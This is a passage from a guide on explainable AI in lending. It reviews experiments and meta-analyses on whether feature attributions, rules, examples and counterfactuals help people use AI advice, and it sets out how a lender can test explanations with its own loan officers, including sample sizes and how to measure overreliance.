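Researchers disagree about which kind of explanation is more dangerous when the AI is wrong. Cau and Spano describe an experiment on predicting incomes in which feature attributions tended to make people follow wrong advice. In Cau and Spano's own earlier experiment on share trading, people followed a confident but mistaken AI more often when they saw examples than when they saw feature attributions or rules. The two experiments differed in subject, AI and displays, so a lender can't tell from them which explanation would mislead its own staff.

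### What the meta-analyses found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, which covered only nine articles, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found that AI advice with explanations improved people's decisions, but they found no detectable benefit from adding explanations to the advice. Haag used 27 articles, containing 33 studies, and also asked whether the kind of explanation made a difference.

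All the studies measured how often people chose correctly between given options. Haag expressed each result as a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation of accuracy among individuals. If that standard deviation is 15 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 equals 7.5 percentage points.

Most of the benefit of AI advice with explanations evidently comes from the advice. People who had both did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations (about 4,589 participants), but better than people who had the advice alone by only 0.09 (7,706 participants). With a standard deviation of 15 points, the second gain is about 1.4 percentage points. A randomly chosen person with the explanation would do better than a randomly chosen person with the advice alone about 52.5 per cent of the time, compared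 with 50 per cent if explanations made no difference.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning the risk that flaws in its design or reporting distorted the result, and the studies with higher risk reported larger gains from explanations. Common problems were failing to explain how the researchers had assigned people to groups and excluding participants afterwards.

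| Studies included | Gain over AI advice alone | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| All except high risk | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Example-based explanation | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactual explanation or anchor | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

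The overall gain is no longer statistically significant without the four studies that had a high risk of bias. In the 17 studies with a low risk, the gain is 0.05, or less than one percentage point under the same assumption.

Haag found no significant difference between the three kinds of explanation in the last three rows (p = .49). Only the interval for feature attribution lies entirely above zero, but that doesn't show it is the best kind. Its interval is narrow largely because the evidence on it is more precise. Ranking it first would repeat the mistake of ranking intervals above points in the house-price experiment.

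The intervals are also wide. The true average effect of counterfactuals could be anywhere from a loss of 0.26 to a gain of 0.21, and either extreme would matter more to a lender than the average effect of explanations as a whole. Haag also grouped counterfactuals, which describe changes that would reverse a decision, with anchors, which give conditions that keep it the same. If one helped and the other hurt, their average would hide the difference, so the analysis doesn't estimate the effect of rule-based explanations separately.

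### Why the null result doesn't refute matching

Haag's comparison tests whether one kind of explanation is better on average across many tasks. Cognitive fit predicts that none will be, because each should do well on some tasks and badly on others. In the invented figures used earlier to test a decision tree, attributions worked far better for loan officers and counterfactuals worked far better for applicants, but both averaged 55 per cent, so comparing the averages would have shown no difference.

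The null result doesn't support the theory, though, because the averages would also be equal if the kind of explanation never mattered or if most participants ignored the explanations. Haag interprets several conflicting experiments as cases of good or bad fit, which is plausible, but nobody had measured the fit before seeing who did well.

The analysis also averaged over fairly similar tasks, in which people always chose between options with the AI's advice in front of them. Haag left out studies in which people had to predict the model's output. Nobody had to find a change that would get them a loan, the task for which counterfactuals seem best suited.

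The result applies fairly directly to the loan officer, who accepts or rejects applications with the AI's score on the screen. The lender shouldn't expect a large improvement from switching from one kind of accurate explanation to another. The result provides almost no evidence either way about whether the kind of explanation matters for the applicant.

To test whether explanations should be matched to tasks, researchers have to give the same kinds of explanation to people doing different tasks and see whether the ranking of the explanations changes. A few have come close to doing this.

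### Rules against weights

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) trained two small neural networks, one to judge wine quality and one to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. They explained each network with either a small decision tree ("rules") or a weight for each feature, like those in the lending formula. Both kinds of explanation were global surrogates that agreed with the network on 90 per cent of the cases shown.

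In the experiment, 340 people each did two tasks with one dataset. First they predicted the network's answer for 40 cases, sometimes with the explanation on the screen and sometimes from memory. Then they tried to reverse its answer for 40 cases by changing a single feature. Some participants saw only rules, some only weights, and some a mixture.

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the answer for mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
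| Predict the answer for wine, explanation hidden | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Reverse the answer for wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |
| Reverse the answer for mushrooms | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Neither rules nor weights were better in every case. Rules were clearly better when people predicted answers about mushrooms, but not when they tried to reverse them. With wine, weights were ahead on both tasks in the table. The ranking thus depended at least as much on the dataset as on the task. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that rules worked better for mushrooms because the features had less regular effects on the answer, while wine quality was closer to a weighted sum. They compared pairs of groups but did not report a test of whether the gap between rules and weights changed with the task or dataset, so the evidence that it did is only suggestive.

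Rules were also harder to remember. People who had learned them predicted the network's answers much better with the tree in view than without it, on both datasets. For people who had learned weights, hiding the explanation made no significant difference. Remembering the explanation matters only when it isn't always on the screen, as might be the case for a loan officer who has to answer questions on the phone.

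In the wine task, people given weights succeeded far more often at reversing the model's answer than people given rules. This is counterintuitive because rules contain thresholds, which seem more helpful to someone who wants to change a decision, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues say when they introduce the two kinds of explanation. The rules probably did worse because the tree's thresholds were slightly off the network's own boundary and people with rules tended to make smaller changes. An explanation that suits the task can therefore still fail if it is inaccurate near the boundary. If a surrogate rule told the refused applicant that £55,000 was enough when the model required £58,000, an applicant who followed it exactly would be refused again.

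To find out how people used the explanations, Bin Rawshan and colleagues had first asked 24 students to think aloud. They identified seven strategies and built a computer model of a user who chooses among them according to

**value of a strategy = chance of success − γ × expected time**

Here γ (gamma) is how much the person minds spending time. This makes mental effort, the central idea of cognitive fit, testable. With weights, a person could do rough arithmetic or judge by the features that contributed most. In the simulation for wine, where the numbers are large, arithmetic was right only 48.1 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for judging by the main features. For mushrooms, where the numbers are smaller, arithmetic was right 62.7 per cent of the time and judging by the main features 52.8 per cent. The task and the kind of explanation were the same in both cases, so even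 the size of the numbers can affect how well an explanation works. The lender might therefore benefit from rounding its attributions.

The simulated users' accuracy correlated strongly with the participants' accuracy when predicting answers (0.91) and less strongly when reversing them (0.72). The researchers had excluded another 300 people who failed questions about the displays, so the results describe people who could already read a small decision tree or a list of weights.

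### Other tests of the match

Wang, Dai and Jin (2026), in *Task-Driven Explanation Strategies*, report that the better kind of explanation depended on the task, as cognitive fit theory predicts. In two experiments with 293 and 323 people, examples led to better performance than feature attributions when people made decisions with an AI, but feature attributions led to better performance in creative work. Recordings of brain activity from two smaller groups suggested that examples made the decisions less taxing and that feature attributions encouraged people to think more freely.

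This is the most direct support for matching, but creative work is very different from lending. The finding for decisions is also hard to reconcile with the loan experiment, in which examples had no measurable effect. Labels like "decision-making" are probably too broad for a theory about what people must work out in their heads.

The kinds of explanation may also be too coarse. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) uses simulated users to compare feature attributions with different properties, and studies with real users to validate the simulation. In the simulation, faithful attributions were best for finding out whether a model used a forbidden feature. Robust attributions, which vary little between similar inputs, were best for working out how a change in the input would affect the output. Sparse attributions, which name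 only a few features, were best for predicting the output under time pressure. Two SHAP charts with different settings could therefore suit different readers, although both count as "feature attribution" in every experiment described above.

How researchers measure understanding is a further complication. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) describes a study of a system that makes recommendations to groups. Participants predicted its output, worked out what would change the output, or looked for errors. Working out what would change the output took nearly two minutes on average, while predicting it took about 50 seconds and finding an error about 40. Those times were nearly the same whether people had a written explanation, a graph or no explanation. A study that used only one of these tasks could easily have reached a different conclusion about how well people understood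 the system.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) gives a reason to be cautious about all tests in which people predict the model's output. Such a test forces people to study the explanation, which they can ignore when they make real decisions with the AI's advice. The rules that worked well for mushrooms might therefore not help a loan officer who reads only the score.

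### When the answer is missing altogether

Cognitive fit concerns how hard it is to get an answer out of a display that contains it. The lender has a more basic problem when the display doesn't contain the answer. For example, the refused applicant's attributions leave out the approval line, so nobody can work out from them that £58,000 would be enough. This follows from what the attributions contain, so it doesn't need an experiment to establish it, and average results across experiments couldn't overturn it.

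So the advice to start from the reader's question has a firmer basis than the experiments on cognitive fit, because the lender can check by hand whether an explanation contains what the reader asked for. If only one candidate does, the lender can use that one. Evidence about fit matters when several candidates contain the answer, such as the formula and the counterfactual, or a rule and a table of the same limits. The experiments don't reliably rank these candidates, so the lender might as well start with the one that requires the least arithmetic.

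Readers also need to notice when the answer is missing, but Xuan and colleagues found that they rarely do. The applicant can be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't answer their question, so a poor match may not lead to confusion or complaints.

### Trust

Many organisations offer explanations in the hope that people will trust their AI more. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 between explainability and trust (0.194 in their discussion), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They call this moderate in the abstract, but it is weak by the scale the paper uses. Squaring it gives 0.04, so differences in explainability account for about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

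About 78 per cent of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the correlation of 0.196 is an average over situations where explanations matter a good deal and others where they hardly matter. The correlation also can't show that explanations caused the trust, because people who already trust a system may be more inclined to call it explainable.

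Sometimes people's trust depends on something other than the explanation. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. Detailed explanations of the calculation did little to change their view of the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers had built it, rather than a company seeking profit. A lender doesn't have this advantage and is unlikely to gain it by providing a better chart.

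Even a strong effect on trust would not show that an explanation was good, because an explanation that reveals a fault ought to reduce trust. When LIME showed that a classifier relied on the word "Posting", the right response was to stop using the classifier. Judged by a survey of users' trust, that explanation would have counted as a failure. Atf and Lewis advise designers to work on trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, rather than trust, which is something people feel or decide.

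In the loan experiment, most participants followed the AI's high-confidence advice whether it was right or wrong. The AI gave such advice on four of the eight loans. Cau and Spano report that 90.4 and 85.4 per cent of participants followed it on the two loans where it was right, and 85.4 and 72.9 per cent on the two where it was wrong. Anything that made these participants trust the AI more would have led to a few more correct decisions on the first two loans and some more incorrect ones on the other two.

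In the house-price experiment, by contrast, relying more on the AI was probably useful, because people tended to make larger errors when they set the price themselves. The interval group was more willing to use the AI, which may have improved the group's results. But the AI's quality never varied, so Röber and colleagues couldn't tell whether the same people would have relied less on a worse AI. They say a future study should deliberately vary the AI's quality.

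## Test the chosen explanation with its intended users

Published experiments don't reliably rank the kinds of explanation, and none of them used this lender's officers, files or model, so the lender has to run its own test. In a simple design, loan officers do their normal job on past applications, and the lender varies only what the screen shows them.

### Who takes part and what they see

The lender first needs files for which it knows the right answer. Repayment records exist only for people who got a loan, so senior staff should recheck the refusals without seeing the model's score. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had three independent experts decide which used cars were overpriced, then asked 240 people to judge the same cars with an AI's help.

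The lender then assigns officers at random to one of these arms:

- the file alone, with no AI
- the file and the model's advice
- the file, the advice and the attributions
- the file, the advice and a counterfactual

Each additional candidate explanation needs its own arm. The test also needs an arm with advice alone, because without it the lender would credit the explanation with the effect of the advice. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, asked people whether the share of fat in a meal was above a given level. They were right 46 per cent of the time with no AI, 68 per cent with its advice and 74 per cent with advice and an explanation. Explanations added 6 percentage points, but comparing only the first and last figures would suggest that they added 28.

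Some influential studies don't test users with the model alone, without explanations. In one, described in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022), five anaesthetists were better at judging the risk of low blood oxygen during surgery when they had a model and SHAP explanations than when they worked on their own.

The participants should be the people who will use the explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used novices. Participants' experience with AI can change the result. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), text explanations misled people with no experience of AI into accepting a wrong suggestion 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for people with experience.

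The test should also use the real task, with the usual time pressure, the usual rate of AI mistakes and every option officers normally have. If they can normally refer a difficult file to a manager, they should be able to do so in the test. Across the five experiments in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to leave a question unanswered, although the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy partly restored that willingness. An unpaid test without the referral option could therefore exaggerate how readily officers follow bad advice.

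Applicants need a different test, because they don't approve or refuse anything. The lender can give them an invented refusal with an explanation, ask what they would change, and run that change through the model. A comparison group gets a letter with the decision but no explanation. The cases must be invented because the lender can't withhold a legally required explanation from someone it has actually refused.

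Neither test needs much programming. *WebXAII* (Leguy, Jean and colleagues, 2025) offers free software that shows participants prepared cases, explanations and questionnaires, and records their answers.

### Why trust is the wrong target

Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A single accuracy figure can't measure this, so the lender should report officers' accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. In an invented example, the AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, and an explanation makes officers trust it more.

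| | Advice alone | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 20 | 14 | 18 |
| Wrong answers overridden | 6 | 2 |
| Total times officers followed the AI | 86 | 94 |
| Correct decisions | 72 + 6 = 78 | 76 + 2 = 78 |

Officers followed the AI more often, and a survey would probably find that they trusted it more. But their decisions were no better, and they caught 2 of its 20 mistakes instead of 6. They would have done slightly better by accepting every answer, which gives 80 correct decisions.

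The two groups' scores are equal here but would differ if the AI's accuracy changed. If the AI were right in only 70 cases and officers behaved as before, those with advice alone would get 63 + 9 = 72 right and those with the explanation would get 66.5 + 3 = 69.5. If it were right in 90, the explanation group would get 86.5 right and the advice-only group 84.

The used-car study had a similar result. The AI judged 75 per cent of the cars correctly. Some participants saw only its overall verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, each with a written explanation. The fuller display raised participants' accuracy from 61.8 to 66.9 per cent. They followed correct advice more often (77.4 per cent, up from 67.8) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4 per cent, down from 43.8). Mishra and colleagues conclude that the conditions differed in how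 much people followed the AI, with no sign that anyone got better at spotting its mistakes. All four groups did worse than the AI alone.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Explanations written by a language model, in neutral or persuasive wording, did not change people's accuracy compared with seeing the AI's prediction alone. There was evidence that people followed the AI more when they saw explanations, both when it was right and when it was wrong.

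The lender should also record the time spent on each file. Once the decisions are finished, it can show officers a few new files with the explanation but without the model's answer, and ask them to predict that answer. It should ask about trust last. The question is still worth asking because an officer who distrusts a good explanation may stop reading it, but the responses shouldn't decide which explanation the lender chooses.

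### How many people the test needs

Suppose officers are right 75 per cent of the time with advice alone, and the lender wants to detect a rise to 80 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect of that size (the test's power). The usual approximation is

**decisions per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²**

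The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power, and p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. This gives 7.84 × (0.1875 + 0.16) ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,090 independent decisions per arm.

Decisions by the same officer aren't independent, since a careful officer tends to be careful throughout. If each officer makes 20 decisions and the correlation between them is 0.05, the lender must multiply the required number of decisions by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each arm then needs about 2,126 decisions, or 107 officers, so four arms need 428 officers.

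Few lenders have that many loan officers. Twenty-five people per arm are enough to detect a rise from 75 to 85 per cent, but a test that small will probably miss smaller gains. The lender could also have every officer work in every arm, with different files and in random order, and compare each officer's results across the arms. This removes differences between officers from the comparison, though someone who learns from an explanation may apply the lesson in the arm without one.

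The AI's mistakes need a separate sample-size calculation because they are rarer. If the AI is wrong in a fifth of cases, each officer sees four mistakes. Detecting a rise from 30 to 40 per cent in the share of mistakes that officers catch would take 102 people per arm, so the larger test would be just large enough. Detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent would take 395 per arm.

The choice of files can also affect the result. In the used-car experiment, some cars were much harder to judge than others, while accuracy hardly varied from person to person after allowing for the other factors. A test with only ten files could favour one explanation because it happened to suit those ten. The lender should draw files from a large pool, use the same pool in every arm, and allow for differences between files in the analysis.

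### Shortcuts that gave the wrong answer

It is easier to ask people which explanation they prefer, or to check whether they can predict the AI's answers. Buçinca and colleagues tested both shortcuts using their questions about fat. One explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised.

In the prediction task, 183 people were equally accurate with both explanations, at 64 per cent, and 62 per cent preferred the similar meals. Another 102 people made the decision about fat themselves. Among those who saw explanations, 63 per cent preferred the list of ingredients. But when the AI was wrong, they were right 63 per cent of the time with the similar meals and only 48 per cent with the list. Neither accuracy in the prediction task nor the preferences of the people making the decisions would have led a designer to choose the similar meals, which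 helped more when the AI was wrong. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

They also asked 11 people to think aloud while deciding. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people in the prediction task had. Talking probably made them study the explanations more closely than they otherwise would have. A lender can learn a lot from hearing a few officers think aloud, but it should do this before the main test, with officers who won't take part in that test.

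### What changed when fraud analysts worked under realistic conditions

Even a test with the right users can mislead if the task differs from their job. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with three professional fraud analysts who review online purchases when a model's score is inconclusive. The analysts first saw only the transaction data, then also the model's score, and finally an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (an attribution method for tree models). Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts under conditions closer to the analysts' job.

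| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Seconds | Accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Seconds | Revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| The same with LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| The same with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
| The same with SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
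| The same with random features | not tested | not tested | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| The same with irrelevant features | not tested | not tested | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In the first experiment, the score seemed to reduce accuracy and explanations seemed to recover most of the loss, though the recovery wasn't statistically significant. In the second, the score improved accuracy and explanations had no detectable further effect on it. Explanations also slowed the analysts down, significantly so for SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Explanations made of random features, or of irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase, led to much the same decisions as real ones.

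The first experiment had raised the share of fraud to half of all cases. The second used the actual rate of 15 per cent, let analysts pass suspicious purchases to a senior colleague, and included 500 transactions per arm instead of 200 or 300. At that fraud rate, an analyst who approved everything would be 85 per cent accurate, more than in any row of the table, but would stop no fraud. Amarasinghe and colleagues therefore also measured financial losses, counting a blocked honest purchase as a loss of 0.8 times its value and an approved fraud as 3 times its value. A lender should set similar weights for good applicants it refuses and bad loans it makes.

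The analysts said they were sure of their decision 24 per cent of the time with the score alone and 36 per cent of the time with LIME, the method with the highest loss of revenue in the table. Despite their greater confidence, they did not pass significantly fewer cases to a senior colleague.

Because so much changed at once, nobody can tell which change reversed the result. Both experiments relied on three people, who saw the explanations in a fixed order. The researchers suspect that these participants learned to ignore the explanations, which is a good reason to randomise the order. The comparison still shows that a lender shouldn't trust a test on an even mix of good and bad applicants when its real applicants are a very different mix.

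### Wrong explanations and abandoned judgments

Some of the explanations officers see will be inaccurate, so the test should show what happens when they are. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, built an artificial task in which they knew exactly which part of a curve decided the AI's answer. They showed 200 people curves with a highlighted region that overlapped the true region by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent, then asked them to predict the AI's answer.

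| Overlap with the true region | Correct predictions (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

An explanation that was 70 per cent correct was therefore almost useless to most people. Even with perfect highlighting, many still performed close to chance, and only 14 of 51 could describe the pattern that decided the answer. People's ratings of the explanations matched their performance only when the highlighting was fully correct, so a satisfaction survey is least informative when an explanation is faulty.

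Bad explanations can also make decisions worse. Baer and colleagues describe a bird-identification experiment in which incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, especially for people who weren't experts. In another experiment, on architectural styles, people who had seen incorrect explanations also did worse when they later worked without the AI. *Imperfections of XAI* (2025) also found, in a study of 136 participants, that imperfect explanations affected both how much people relied on the AI and how well they performed with it. The lender could include a few files with a deliberately wrong explanation and count how many officers notice.

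More worryingly, an officer may reach the right decision and then abandon it after seeing the AI's. To detect this, the lender has to record the officer's decision before showing the AI's. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, did this with 200 people, who judged whether twelve used cars were worth more than $15,000. Half of the AI's answers were deliberately wrong, and about half of the participants saw SHAP explanations. On average, participants abandoned 1.0 correct judgments for wrong advice and corrected only 0.6 wrong ones, so consulting the AI made their judgments slightly less accurate overall.

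The paper partly attributes the abandonment of correct judgments to explanations. People who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and people with those beliefs abandoned more correct judgments. But the researchers measured these beliefs in a questionnaire after the task, so the beliefs may not have caused the behaviour. The direct correlation between seeing SHAP explanations and abandoning correct judgments was 0.105, too small to distinguish from chance with 200 people. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people abandon correct judgments than that explanations cause them to.

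The lender could also ask each participant to decide once after seeing the AI's advice and again after seeing the explanation. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that, when the AI was wrong, participants' accuracy was 33.67 per cent both before and after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81 to 62.04 per cent. This method needs fewer participants, but people may be reluctant to revise an answer they have just given, so it could understate the explanation's effect.

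Asking people for a first decision also changes how they work, as it seemed to in the apartment-price experiments. If officers won't have to make a first decision in their normal work, the lender should ask for one only in a separate part of the test.

### What to do with a null result

"No significant difference" can mean that an explanation doesn't help or that the test was too small to tell. Before the test, the lender should decide on the smallest gain that would justify the explanation. With 107 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 3.5 percentage points on either side of the measured gain. If the measured gain is zero, the lender can rule out a gain of 5 points but not one of 3.

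Baer and colleagues handled this by also testing whether they could rule out a loss of 10 points or more. They could rule it out when overlap was between 55 and 70 per cent, so they reported no meaningful difference there. Between 85 and 100 per cent, they could neither detect a loss nor rule out one that large, so they called the result inconclusive.

If the lender can rule out a worthwhile gain, the simplest response is to drop the explanation from the officer's screen, because reading it takes time. In the second fraud experiment, the three real methods added between 6 and 16 seconds per transaction. At 16 seconds each, 200 files would take an extra 53 minutes.

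Another option is to change the explanation's form. The fraud analysts suggested using the attributions to rearrange the screen so that they could find the most relevant data without scanning everything. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict implies about the AI's reliability. Matschak and colleagues suggest warning people where explanations may be imprecise and reminding them that the final decision is theirs. None of these papers tested its suggestion, so a changed explanation needs its own test. The lender should also limit how many versions it tries. If five versions have no effect, there is a 23 per cent chance that at least one of five independent tests will show a significant difference.

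The lender may also have to keep an explanation because the law requires it or applicants need it to contest a refusal, even if it doesn't improve officers' decisions. It can then store the explanation with the file and send it to the applicant, but leave it off the officer's screen. The test should match the explanation's purpose. For example, the lender could give people a payslip showing an income of £58,000 and a refusal letter stating £40,000, then count how many find the mistake and know how to challenge it.

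None of this applies if officers caught clearly fewer of the AI's mistakes with the explanation than without it. That is evidence that the explanation does harm, so the lender should remove it from the decision screen even if average accuracy stayed the same.

### What to record and when to test again

The lender should write down its main measure, its smallest worthwhile gain and its rules for excluding participants before it sees any results. Afterwards it should keep:

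- the versions of the model and the explanation software, with all their settings
- the files, the correct answers and how staff decided on them
- screenshots of every arm and the exact instructions
- the number of officers, their experience and anyone it excluded
- accuracy with right and wrong advice, time, predictions of the model and stated trust, for each arm
- the decision it took and the reasons for it

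The lender needs to test the explanation again when it changes the content or display, shows it to a different kind of reader, or starts lending to a different kind of customer. It also needs to retest after retraining the model if the model's accuracy or typical mistakes change, because an explanation that encourages officers to follow the AI does more harm when the AI is wrong more often.

The fraud analysts' growing indifference to explanations suggests that habits also change when nothing else does. Between full tests, the lender can tell officers that some of their files will be checks, then mix in a few invented applications with wrong advice each month. If officers used to catch the wrong advice in 6 of 20 such applications and now catch it in 2 of 20, the lender should run the full test again.
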